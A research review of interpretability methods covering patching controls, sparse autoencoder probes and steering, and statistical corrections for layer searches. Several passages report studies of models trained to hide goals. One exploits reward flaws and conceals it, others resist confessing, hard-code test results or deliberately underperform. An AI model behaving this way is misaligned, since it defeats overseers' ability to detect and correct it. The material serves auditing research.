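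The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the intended effect.

| What the team patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
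| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the signal. Testing the directions on held-out names, objects and sentence templates did not expose the problem. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

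GPT-2 has many disconnected directions. Each MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on what it adds to the residual stream.

This may also help explain why ROME works at layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is often roughly equivalent to intervening on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001.

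### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several of the researchers who developed DAS co-wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They think these results simply reflect how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well have a disconnected part.

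They also argue that the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation. Their example is a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It turns a number x into (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries x to the output, but removing the disconnected part of its direction and patching along the rest preserves only 20 per cent of the effect. Copying from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

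That figure depends on the length of the vector. The vector left after the removal is shorter than the original direction, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes the test. But the illusory direction in this network, which combines the first two numbers, then passes too. With the shorter vectors, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice the share that the correct one keeps. The broader criticism is therefore right about this network, because the test can't separate the correct direction from the illusory one at either length. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

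Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They note that the right name's lead over the wrong one can fall by half without changing any answers, for example if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues consider a 47 per cent reduction in this lead important because several components contribute to the signal, and three with effects that large would reliably change the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

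The two teams agree about where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, the learned direction produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent of the time in the MLP. The teams disagree mostly about what to call a direction that has an effect only when it is patched on its own. Whatever it is called, the direction's success doesn't show that the MLP carries the signal when the model runs normally, because patching the whole MLP didn't have the predicted effect.

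*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching the whole. If an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction. In the example of the two numbers, patching one diagonal raises the second number by 1, patching the other lowers it by 1, and patching both leaves it at 0.

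They also calculated how large the excess can be in the simplest case, where the output depends on the same direction for every input:

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction the output depends on. The best direction has 1.2 times the effect of the whole activation at 45 degrees, and 3.4 times at 80 degrees.

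DAS usually looks for directions with large effects, so it tends to find ones whose effect exceeds that of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models at the last state before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS exceeded this effect on almost all tasks. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input rather than maximize the effect. The residual-stream direction in the table also had a larger effect than the whole activation, so by this standard it probably looks somewhat stronger than it should.

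### Scrambling the labels

Patching the whole activation shows whether a component matters, but not whether it matters because of the concept in the theory. *What Would Falsify It?* tested controls for this on the question of whether a model, when it explains its answer, reuses the part of the prompt that caused the answer.

The study gave models multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Before each question, it added a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked to explain the answer, the models attributed it to the cue in only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases. A model may still use the cue internally while writing an explanation that doesn't mention it, so the study also examined the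 models' internal computations.

The study tried three methods that researchers often use to show that a model uses a piece of information. The first was to look for a few components that account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation. The best components had 1.85 times the effect of random components of the same kind from the same layers. This fell short of the ratio of 2 that the study had required, because a few components can have large effects just because they are important for writing fluent text.

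The next method was to copy activations from the run in which the model answered the question into the run in which it explained the answer. On a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself, this moved the prediction of the explanation's first word by 0.194. But activations from a run in which the cue named a different option moved it by 0.189. The study traced this shared effect to a misalignment between the two prompts. With the alignment fixed, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, indistinguishable from zero, so the effect of copying the activations did not come from which option the cue had named.

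The last method was to find the directions that represent the cue's option in the activations, then erase them. These directions accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation that came from changing the cue. Erasing them had the strongest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.0028 on the same scale. That effect is tiny, but it was reliably above zero and reliably larger than the effect of erasing random directions drawn to resemble the model's activations. Many researchers would have accepted that comparison as a sufficient control.

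The study added a stricter control. It scrambled the labels that recorded which options the cues had named, then fitted new directions to the same activations with the same procedure. Erasing these directions produced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect. The criterion set in advance required this share to be reliably below 50 per cent, so the result failed. The erasures removed about the same amount of activation in both cases, so larger edits do not explain the control's effect. The control was not perfectly matched, because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, but it still shows that most of the effect did not require directions fitted to the right labels.

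### Freezing the site before seeing the outcome

The study also had rules to prevent a search for favourable results. It divided the questions into three groups, one for developing the methods, one for checking them and one for the final test. It chose the layer by how well the cue could be read there, not by whether an intervention worked, and kept that layer for the final test. Methods could change during development, but not after the final results were seen. The study analysed the final group only once, and it did not strengthen an intervention to produce a visible change in the text.

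A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, shows why testing on the final questions was worthwhile. On the questions used for checking, erasing the cue's direction had an effect of 0.0018, which was reliably above zero, and neither control had a clear effect. On the final questions, the effect was −0.0006, which was not reliably different from zero.

The same model did pass another test. The study replaced the activation along the cue's direction with the value from a run with a different cue, instead of erasing it. The effect was 0.00047, reliably larger than both controls, and met every requirement the study had set in advance. The cue had less influence on this model to begin with, raising the rate of the wrong answer by only 29.7 points.

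The study reported this as a pass but warned that the edits were not the same size. The edit along the random direction was about a twelfth as large as the edit along the cue's direction. The edit along the scrambled-label direction was a little over a third as large and produced 16 to 23 per cent of the cue's effect. If effects grow in proportion to the edit, an equal edit would have produced roughly 40 to 65 per cent of the cue's effect, which might well have failed the 50 per cent rule. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer that the model had to explain, so even a pass with equal edits couldn't show that the model was using the identity of the option.

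*What Would Falsify It?* is also cautious about failure, concluding only that the theory is "not established" when an intervention fails its control. The model might still use the cue at another layer, in a form that one direction can't capture, or through other components. That conclusion is right here, partly because the study chose each layer by how well the cue could be read from it, which led to layers 2 and 3, where the model may not yet have used the cue for anything. But if a failure can never mean more than "not established", the test can do little to disprove the theory. To count a failure against the theory, researchers need evidence that the test would have succeeded if the theory were true.

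### Moving a head's role to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for such evidence in the attention heads of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. If a head carries the operation that a question asks for, copying its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question should make the model add.

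One head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B seemed to be involved in answering questions about times. Ablating it along with four others made the right answer to these questions about 6.5 times less probable and had much less effect on other kinds of question. Researchers could also read information about the task from the heads' activations. Restoring the first head's normal activation in the prompt reversed 82 per cent of the effect of ablating it. Many researchers would conclude from this that the head helps to select the operation.

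Quirke then copied the head's activation from a question that required adding hours into one that required subtracting them, which made the answer to the addition question 3.4 times as probable. But in a control where both questions required the same operation, copying the activation made the answer to the source question 3.8 times as probable. The head had therefore carried over something general about the source prompt, not addition in particular.

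None of the heads Quirke tested transferred an operation cleanly. In Llama-3-8B, restoring one head's activation repaired all the damage on questions about digits, but copying it to another question changed the log-probability of the other question's answer by only 0.001. The full transfer test covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and many of its results lack confidence intervals.

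Quirke checked whether the test could detect a transferable operation by trying it on cases where one was known to exist. Adding a known task direction to prompts that did not specify the task raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 per cent. But the same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is closer to what the attention heads had to overcome. Quirke also trained three tiny networks to add and subtract. One developed a compact representation of the operation, and changing it made the network switch operations 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the best random control. The other two did not form a strong representation like this, so they couldn't be used to check the test.

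These checks show that the general approach can work, but not that it would detect an operation carried by attention heads in a large model. Quirke therefore leaves open the possibility that such heads exist. The results are evidence against the stronger claim that these particular heads carry an instruction to add that works in other prompts, but a head could help with addition without carrying one.

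### Controls that would make success informative

The right control depends on how else the intervention could have succeeded:

| Another way the intervention could succeed | Control | Result that would support the theory |
|---|---|---|
| The edit works at many sites | Search equally hard for the best edit at random sites | The chosen site does better than nearly all of them |
| The edit activates a dormant pathway | Patch the whole component | The whole component has a similar effect |
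| The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels | Fit a direction to scrambled labels and make an edit of the same size | The scrambled direction has much less effect |
| The patch transfers the prompt's general context | Copy from a prompt that differs in other ways but has the same value of the concept | The answer changes much less |

Comparing the network with a randomly initialized copy wouldn't replace these controls, because it can't show that one site matters more than another.

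Suppose a team predicts that one attention head carries truthfulness, and fixes that choice before editing anything. It then searches for the best edit at that head and at 99 random heads, with the same training data, computing time and limits on what each edit can read. If the chosen head is no different from the others, it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. If a head that really carries truthfulness would come first 60 per cent of the time, that result is 60 times as likely if the theory is true as it is if the head is no different from the rest. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, edits at five of 24 random heads were as effective as editing the whole model, so even a chosen head that matched those five would have had a p-value of (1 + 5)/(24 + 1), or 0.24.

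The team could make failure informative too by training several models in which it knows which head carries truthfulness, then running the same test on them. Suppose the known head came first in 90 per cent of those models, and the test worked equally well on the original model. The predicted head would then be about ten times as likely to fail to come first if the theory was false as if it was true, so the team could count a failure as evidence against its theory.

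## Do interpretability methods beat simpler ones on practical tasks?

People can give a whole method undeserved credit, just as they can a single explanation. SHIFT, for example, did well on the biographies, but deleting pronouns and titles worked well too. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which SHIFT relies on, are the main case because researchers invested heavily in them and several teams have since compared them with simpler methods.

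### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that a probe limited to a few SAE features would keep working on new kinds of text, but the prediction failed. A linear probe weighs every number in an activation, so it can exploit accidental differences between its positive and negative examples. The limited probe has less room to do this, so the team expected it to rely on concepts such as danger or violence if the features matched them.

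Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team published the result in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to recognize harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. Some harmful requests came with one of four jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a dangerous text contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless request that looked harmful.

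The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on examples like those it was trained on and over 0.999 on the new kinds. Probes using a single SAE feature did much worse. With about 20 features, SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of text but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of the prediction. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

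The SAEs did help find flaws in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, so it might have done worse without the SAEs.

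### Probes on 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad choice for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had made the front page. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on a model's activations and kept whichever did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether the classifier chosen this way did better on test data.

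With plenty of training data, this person would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes did not improve average performance when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when some labels were wrong or the test text differed from the training text.

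The team used layer 20 for the comparison because the ordinary classifiers did best there, which may have favoured them. But it also chose the SAE settings by their test scores, which favoured the SAEs. The core results held in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used features from every token of a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes this way, the share of datasets on which they beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 per cent, so much of their apparent benefit had come from using more of the prompt.

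*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a pattern in which promising results disappeared whenever the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. The researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win!"

One of their more favourable results partly held up. A single SAE feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences and led the team to suspect errors in a well-known grammar dataset. The combined vote of three language models differed from about 25 per cent of the dataset's labels. Logistic regression could also reveal the errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. The two methods had about the same overall accuracy, so the feature must have done worse on correctly labelled sentences.

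### Steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model to write about them. They sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features at each of four sites, two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For steering, each model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards a concept. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

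score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. These are averages over the four sites, with detection scored like the harmful-request probes:

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
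| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Comparing the two SAE rows helps explain the failure. A language model had written the published feature labels, and many were shallow or wrong. Using labelled examples to choose the feature instead raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor labels explain most of the SAEs' weakness at detection, though counting words did about as well. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

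Arad, Mueller and Belinkov offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). They distinguish features that respond to particular input from features that change the output, and find that few do both. One feature in an early layer activated on the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Another, in a later layer, promoted words about hair, although it activated on unrelated text. Amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. They therefore gave each feature an output score, based on how much amplifying it raises the probability of the words it should promote, and discarded features with low scores.

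This brought SAEs much closer to LoRA in the larger model, a two- to threefold improvement by their account:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new set-up, no features discarded | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new set-up, low output scores discarded | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The middle rows show that choosing features accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared before Arad and colleagues discarded any features, so that part must have come from another difference in the set-up, perhaps the choice of steering strength. The filtered scores also average over only the remaining features, whereas LoRA and prompting were scored on every concept. The higher average therefore doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature was filtered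 out.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to fix the labels instead. They matched features to the tags users had given posts in online forums on subjects such as cooking and sport, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. Steering with these features did worse than prompting, but on several forums it scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, including at a layer they had not used to develop the method.

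Jørgensen and Hansen then removed parts of their method. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference. Their selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their old labels, so better labels can't explain the whole improvement. But they took LoRA's score from AxBench without running LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on these simpler concepts than it had in AxBench, so LoRA might have too.

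Researchers are still working out which SAE features to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best approach, and suggests adding features whose directions resemble a probe's. The replies to AxBench show that its SAE scores were too low, but not that SAEs steer better than simpler methods. Repairing the labels also gave up some of the original appeal of SAEs, which was finding concepts without labelled data.

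### Finding what nobody has described

SAEs may be better suited to finding problems that nobody knows to look for. After its negative results, Google DeepMind concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery but that a purpose-made dataset works better when the target is known.

Auditing games directly test whether people can discover a model's hidden goal. One group trains the goal into the model, and other teams, who don't know what it is, look for it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. This is good evidence that auditors can uncover a concealed goal. But four teams are too few to measure what an SAE or any other tool contributed, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the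 answer.

AI agents can replay the game from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents. Both interpretability tools and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, were key to winning. Marks had already cited semantic search as a good baseline that made the game easier than it first seemed. It requires no access to activations, but it requires the training data, which outside auditors may not have.

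AuditBench extends the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour to some versions through example conversations and to others through documents describing it. They also used a weaker or a stronger method to train each version not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses, with 16 attempts for each tool.

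The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue as plain text. The next two best tools also generated many prompts, and none of the three read activations.

Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

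Interpretability tools did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With an SAE, the agent noticed features related to AI governance, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 attempts. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. The team had also used this model to develop its tools, so the SAE's success may not carry over to new behaviours.

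*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) had a similar result when it compared methods for finding differences in behaviour between models. An improved method that asks a language model to describe the differences did about as well as an SAE and usually found more abstract ones. But access to a model's internals has clearly helped in another case. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than prompting methods did. That method doesn't depend on SAEs, and narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training.

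### Audits before release

Laboratories have used some of these tools on real models. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 with two agents, an investigator that has interpretability tools and a second agent that only holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The published assessment detailed the second agent's findings. Steering contributed to the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Google DeepMind notes that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, not from an SAE.

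In real audits, nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell how much a tool helped. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on prompt edits from Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline, which had already measured how each edit changed a model's behaviour. AI agents predicted these changes from a transcript, and some could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but here agents with a tool predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agent.

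The tools usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but they almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published audits sometimes make such causal claims. For example, saying that a model viewed getting round a restriction as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected it. Most of these case studies don't report what an auditor could have concluded from the transcript alone. The behaviours in CHIVE are simpler than those in such audits, so the tools may do better in audits, but nobody has shown that they do.

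### Theory, tool or task

DeepMind's prediction depended on four assumptions. Harmful intent had to be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, the SAE had to have learned those concepts cleanly, none could be missing, and a sparse probe had to select them over misleading cues. Suppose each assumption has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, and the SAE probe wins if all four are true and loses otherwise. Its chance of winning is then 41 per cent. If it loses, the probability of each assumption falls from 80 to 66 per cent, but the loss doesn't show which are false.

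In a further experiment, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. On familiar text, it scored only 0.002 lower than with the real activations, but on new kinds of text it scored 0.048 lower. The SAE had therefore lost relevant information, which is a fault in the tool.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a probe that recognized the phrase "living room". One feature scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after the team translated the text into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. When the team discarded features that an AI model had judged irrelevant, scores on the new text rose by 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for another. The probes' scores had fallen by much more than that, so misleading features were not the main problem.

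Marks thinks the task was also a poor test of the theory. Even a perfect SAE might not give better probes, because the prediction also assumes that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that detecting harmful intent matters for safety, so failing at it counts against SAEs whatever the cause. He also stressed that the team had changed course because of many results, including known flaws in SAEs and the difficulty of finding uses for them. Marks and Nanda both seem right. The result is a good reason to prefer the linear probe for detecting harmful requests, but it is much weaker evidence about whether models represent concepts as SAEs assume.

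A commenter on the exchange suggested that a fairer test would be to predict what the model itself will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. Capturing the model's concept would lower an SAE's score when the task is to predict the labels, but would help it predict the model's behaviour.

Successes need the same scrutiny. In AuditBench, an agent that gave the model plain text to continue did no better than one that used ordinary chat, but success rose to 58.0 per cent when a second AI model wrote the passages. If AuditBench had given that kind of help only to an SAE tool, readers might have credited the SAE. The task also contributed to the success, because continuing documents worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents.

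The agent can also be the reason an audit fails. One AuditBench model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. If we judged the SAE only by the agent's success, it would seem to have found nothing.

### The sceptics' case

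Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) conclude in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They describe a series of methods, including saliency maps and SAEs, that caused excitement and then disappointed. They also cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

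They think the goal itself is mistaken. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, but people can only use an explanation short enough to grasp. Compressing the weights into such an explanation loses the unusual cases, where dangerous failures are most likely. They recommend studying broad patterns of activity instead, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop.

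The argument about compression is stronger against the hope of understanding a whole model than against a partial explanation that answers one question. Marks, who never expected SAEs to give a complete account, argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. The sceptics have a better argument in the practical results, since SAEs have rarely beaten a strong simple method. But "roughly nonexistent" is too strong, because SAEs have helped to find errors in datasets. Representation engineering, the sceptics' alternative, hasn't clearly done better either. Linear artificial tomography, one of its standard techniques, steered slightly worse than SAEs on AxBench.

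The sceptics' evidence also includes cases where one method that uses a model's activations beat another. Linear probes read a model's internals, so their success against SAEs shows that access to those internals can be valuable without a detailed explanation of them. Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if it is used only as a classifier. By that definition, the harmful-request result is evidence against interpretability in general, but not against giving auditors access to activations.

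### A fair contest

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give the same investigating agent different tools and equal help in using them. In one condition, the agent would have only the best methods that don't use activations. In the others, it would also have simple probes and directions, an SAE, or the same SAE with its feature descriptions shuffled. Researchers would develop every tool on one set of models, then freeze it and test it on behaviours not used in development.

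The behaviours should include some that are hard to find by prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify those that deliberately underperformed. Some behaviours should have arisen in ordinary training, because implanted ones may be unusually easy to find. For a few models, researchers should confirm beforehand that the SAE has a relevant feature, so that a failure there would suggest a problem with the agent rather than the SAE.

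The number of behaviours matters more than the number of attempts at each. If an SAE and another tool are equally good, the SAE will still do better on at least 10 of 14 behaviours about 9 per cent of the time by chance. With 40 behaviours, it will do better on at least the same proportion, 28, less than 1 per cent of the time.

If the SAE did no better than its shuffled copy, its descriptions would have contributed nothing. If it beat the shuffled copy but not the simple probes and directions, the descriptions would carry information that auditors could get with less effort. The result would favor the SAE only if it beat the shuffled copy, the simple probes and directions, and the best methods without internal access.

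## How much can choices made after seeing the data change a finding?

SAE probes looked better or worse depending on which tokens the rival probes could use and how strong the baselines were. Every study involves choices like these, and researchers who make them after seeing some results can unintentionally favour a finding. The simplest case is a search over layers, where we can calculate how misleading the best result is likely to be.

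### The best of 32 layers

If the search for a sentiment layer covers 32 layers and none has any effect, independent tests at the 5 per cent level still have about an 81 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The highest-scoring layer will also seem to have a sizeable effect. Measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance error), a single layer's score averages zero, but the highest of 32 scores averages about 2.1, which is above the 1.64 required by a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

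| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Average best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 8 | 34% | 1.4 |
| 32 | 81% | 2.1 |
| 192 | over 99.9% | 2.7 |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 3.2 |

In practice, the random errors of neighbouring layers are correlated. If this makes 32 layers behave like eight independent tests, the chance of a false positive falls to 34 per cent and the average best score to 1.4. Further choices raise both figures again. Trying three steering strengths and two measures at each layer gives 192 combinations, and testing every attention head in a model with 32 heads per layer gives 1,024. Trying other prompts and tasks multiplies the number further. Many of these tests overlap, so the table gives upper limits for them.

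The average best score rises slowly with the number of tests, though. Even among 1,024 independent tests with no real effect, the best would reach 5 standard errors in only about one search in 3,400. Picking the best layer can create the appearance of a modest effect, but it can't explain a very large one if the team has calculated the standard error correctly.

A search across Mistral-7B's 32 layers shows how choosing a layer after seeing the results can weaken the evidence for a finding. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gave the model survey questions along with a description of the respondent, such as their race and political ideology. Robbani then replaced one layer's attention outputs with those from a prompt about a different group, and measured whether the predicted answers moved towards that group's real answers. For groups defined by race and ideology, the effect was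 largest at layer 11. Its p-value was 0.0020 if layer 11 was chosen in advance, but 0.066 after correcting for its selection as the best of 32 layers. The corrected value would have been 0.062 if the 32 tests were independent, so the correlation between layers did not reduce the correction here.

Robbani had in fact chosen layer 11 earlier, from an analysis of how the model represents the groups, so the smaller p-value applies. But someone who saw only the result at layer 11 couldn't tell which p-value to use.

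The unit of analysis mattered even more. There were 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of groups. Treating all 240 questions as independent gave a p-value of 0.0005, even after a correction for the search over layers. Robbani instead relied on the p-value of 0.066, which comes from treating each pair as one observation, because questions about the same pair share that pair's peculiarities.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a general way to correct for a search. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole search over layers, and records the best score. Doing this many times shows how high the best score gets by chance. In that study, none of 200 shuffled searches over 29 layers scored as high as the real one, so the p-value was 1/201. The researcher doesn't need to estimate how many independent tests the layers amount to, because the shuffled searches contain the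 same correlations between layers as the real one.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same kind of correction when comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another. Without it, the best match overstates how similar two unrelated models are, and the overstatement grows with the number of layer pairs.

Choosing what to analyze after seeing the data sometimes changes a result very little. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that choosing layers this way inflated its scores for detecting hallucinations by at most 0.010, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a signal is strong across many layers, choosing among them has little effect on the score.

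### Three layers in a row

One safeguard is to require several neighbouring layers to pass together, but correlation between layers makes this much more likely to happen by chance. If layers were independent, three in a row would pass by chance in only about half a per cent of searches through 48 layers.

In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often a three-layer rule reports a false signal than a five-layer rule does. They trained probes on the 48 blocks of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, to find where other molecules bind to a protein. When they shuffled the labels so that there was no signal to find, the three-layer rule still reported one in 12 to 17 per cent of searches, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for the five-layer rule. In a simulation where a weak signal began at stage 20, the three-layer rule placed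 its start at stage 1.

Correlation between layers makes it less likely that any layer will pass by chance, but if one does, its neighbours are more likely to pass too. This means a smooth hump in a plot of 32 layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single chance result can produce it.

### Testing the winner again

Testing the best-scoring layer on held-out data removes the advantage it gained from luck. If no layer has any effect, that layer's average score falls from 2.1 standard errors to zero on new data, and it has a 5 per cent chance of passing again. Real effects also shrink on held-out data. Robbani also searched 1,024 attention heads for the one whose representation of demographic groups best matched the differences in their survey answers. For groups defined by age and party, the best head's correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 on held-out data. For race and religion,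 where the signal was weakest, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. When the groups were shuffled, the best head still reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in one search out of 20.

A layer can pass a test on held-out data without mattering more than the other layers. If ten layers all have a true effect of 3 standard errors, the one that scores highest in the search will average about 4.5 there and 3 on new data, which is still a clear success. But the other nine will also average 3 on new data, and the chosen layer has only a 1 in 10 chance of scoring highest again. To show that it matters more than the others, the team has to test them on the new data as well.

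*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) is unusually clear about this limit. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, a passage and a table that assigned a symbol to each of several languages. The model had to answer with the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri then patched the residual stream near the end of the prompt with activations from a passage in another language, and checked whether the model answered with that language's symbol.

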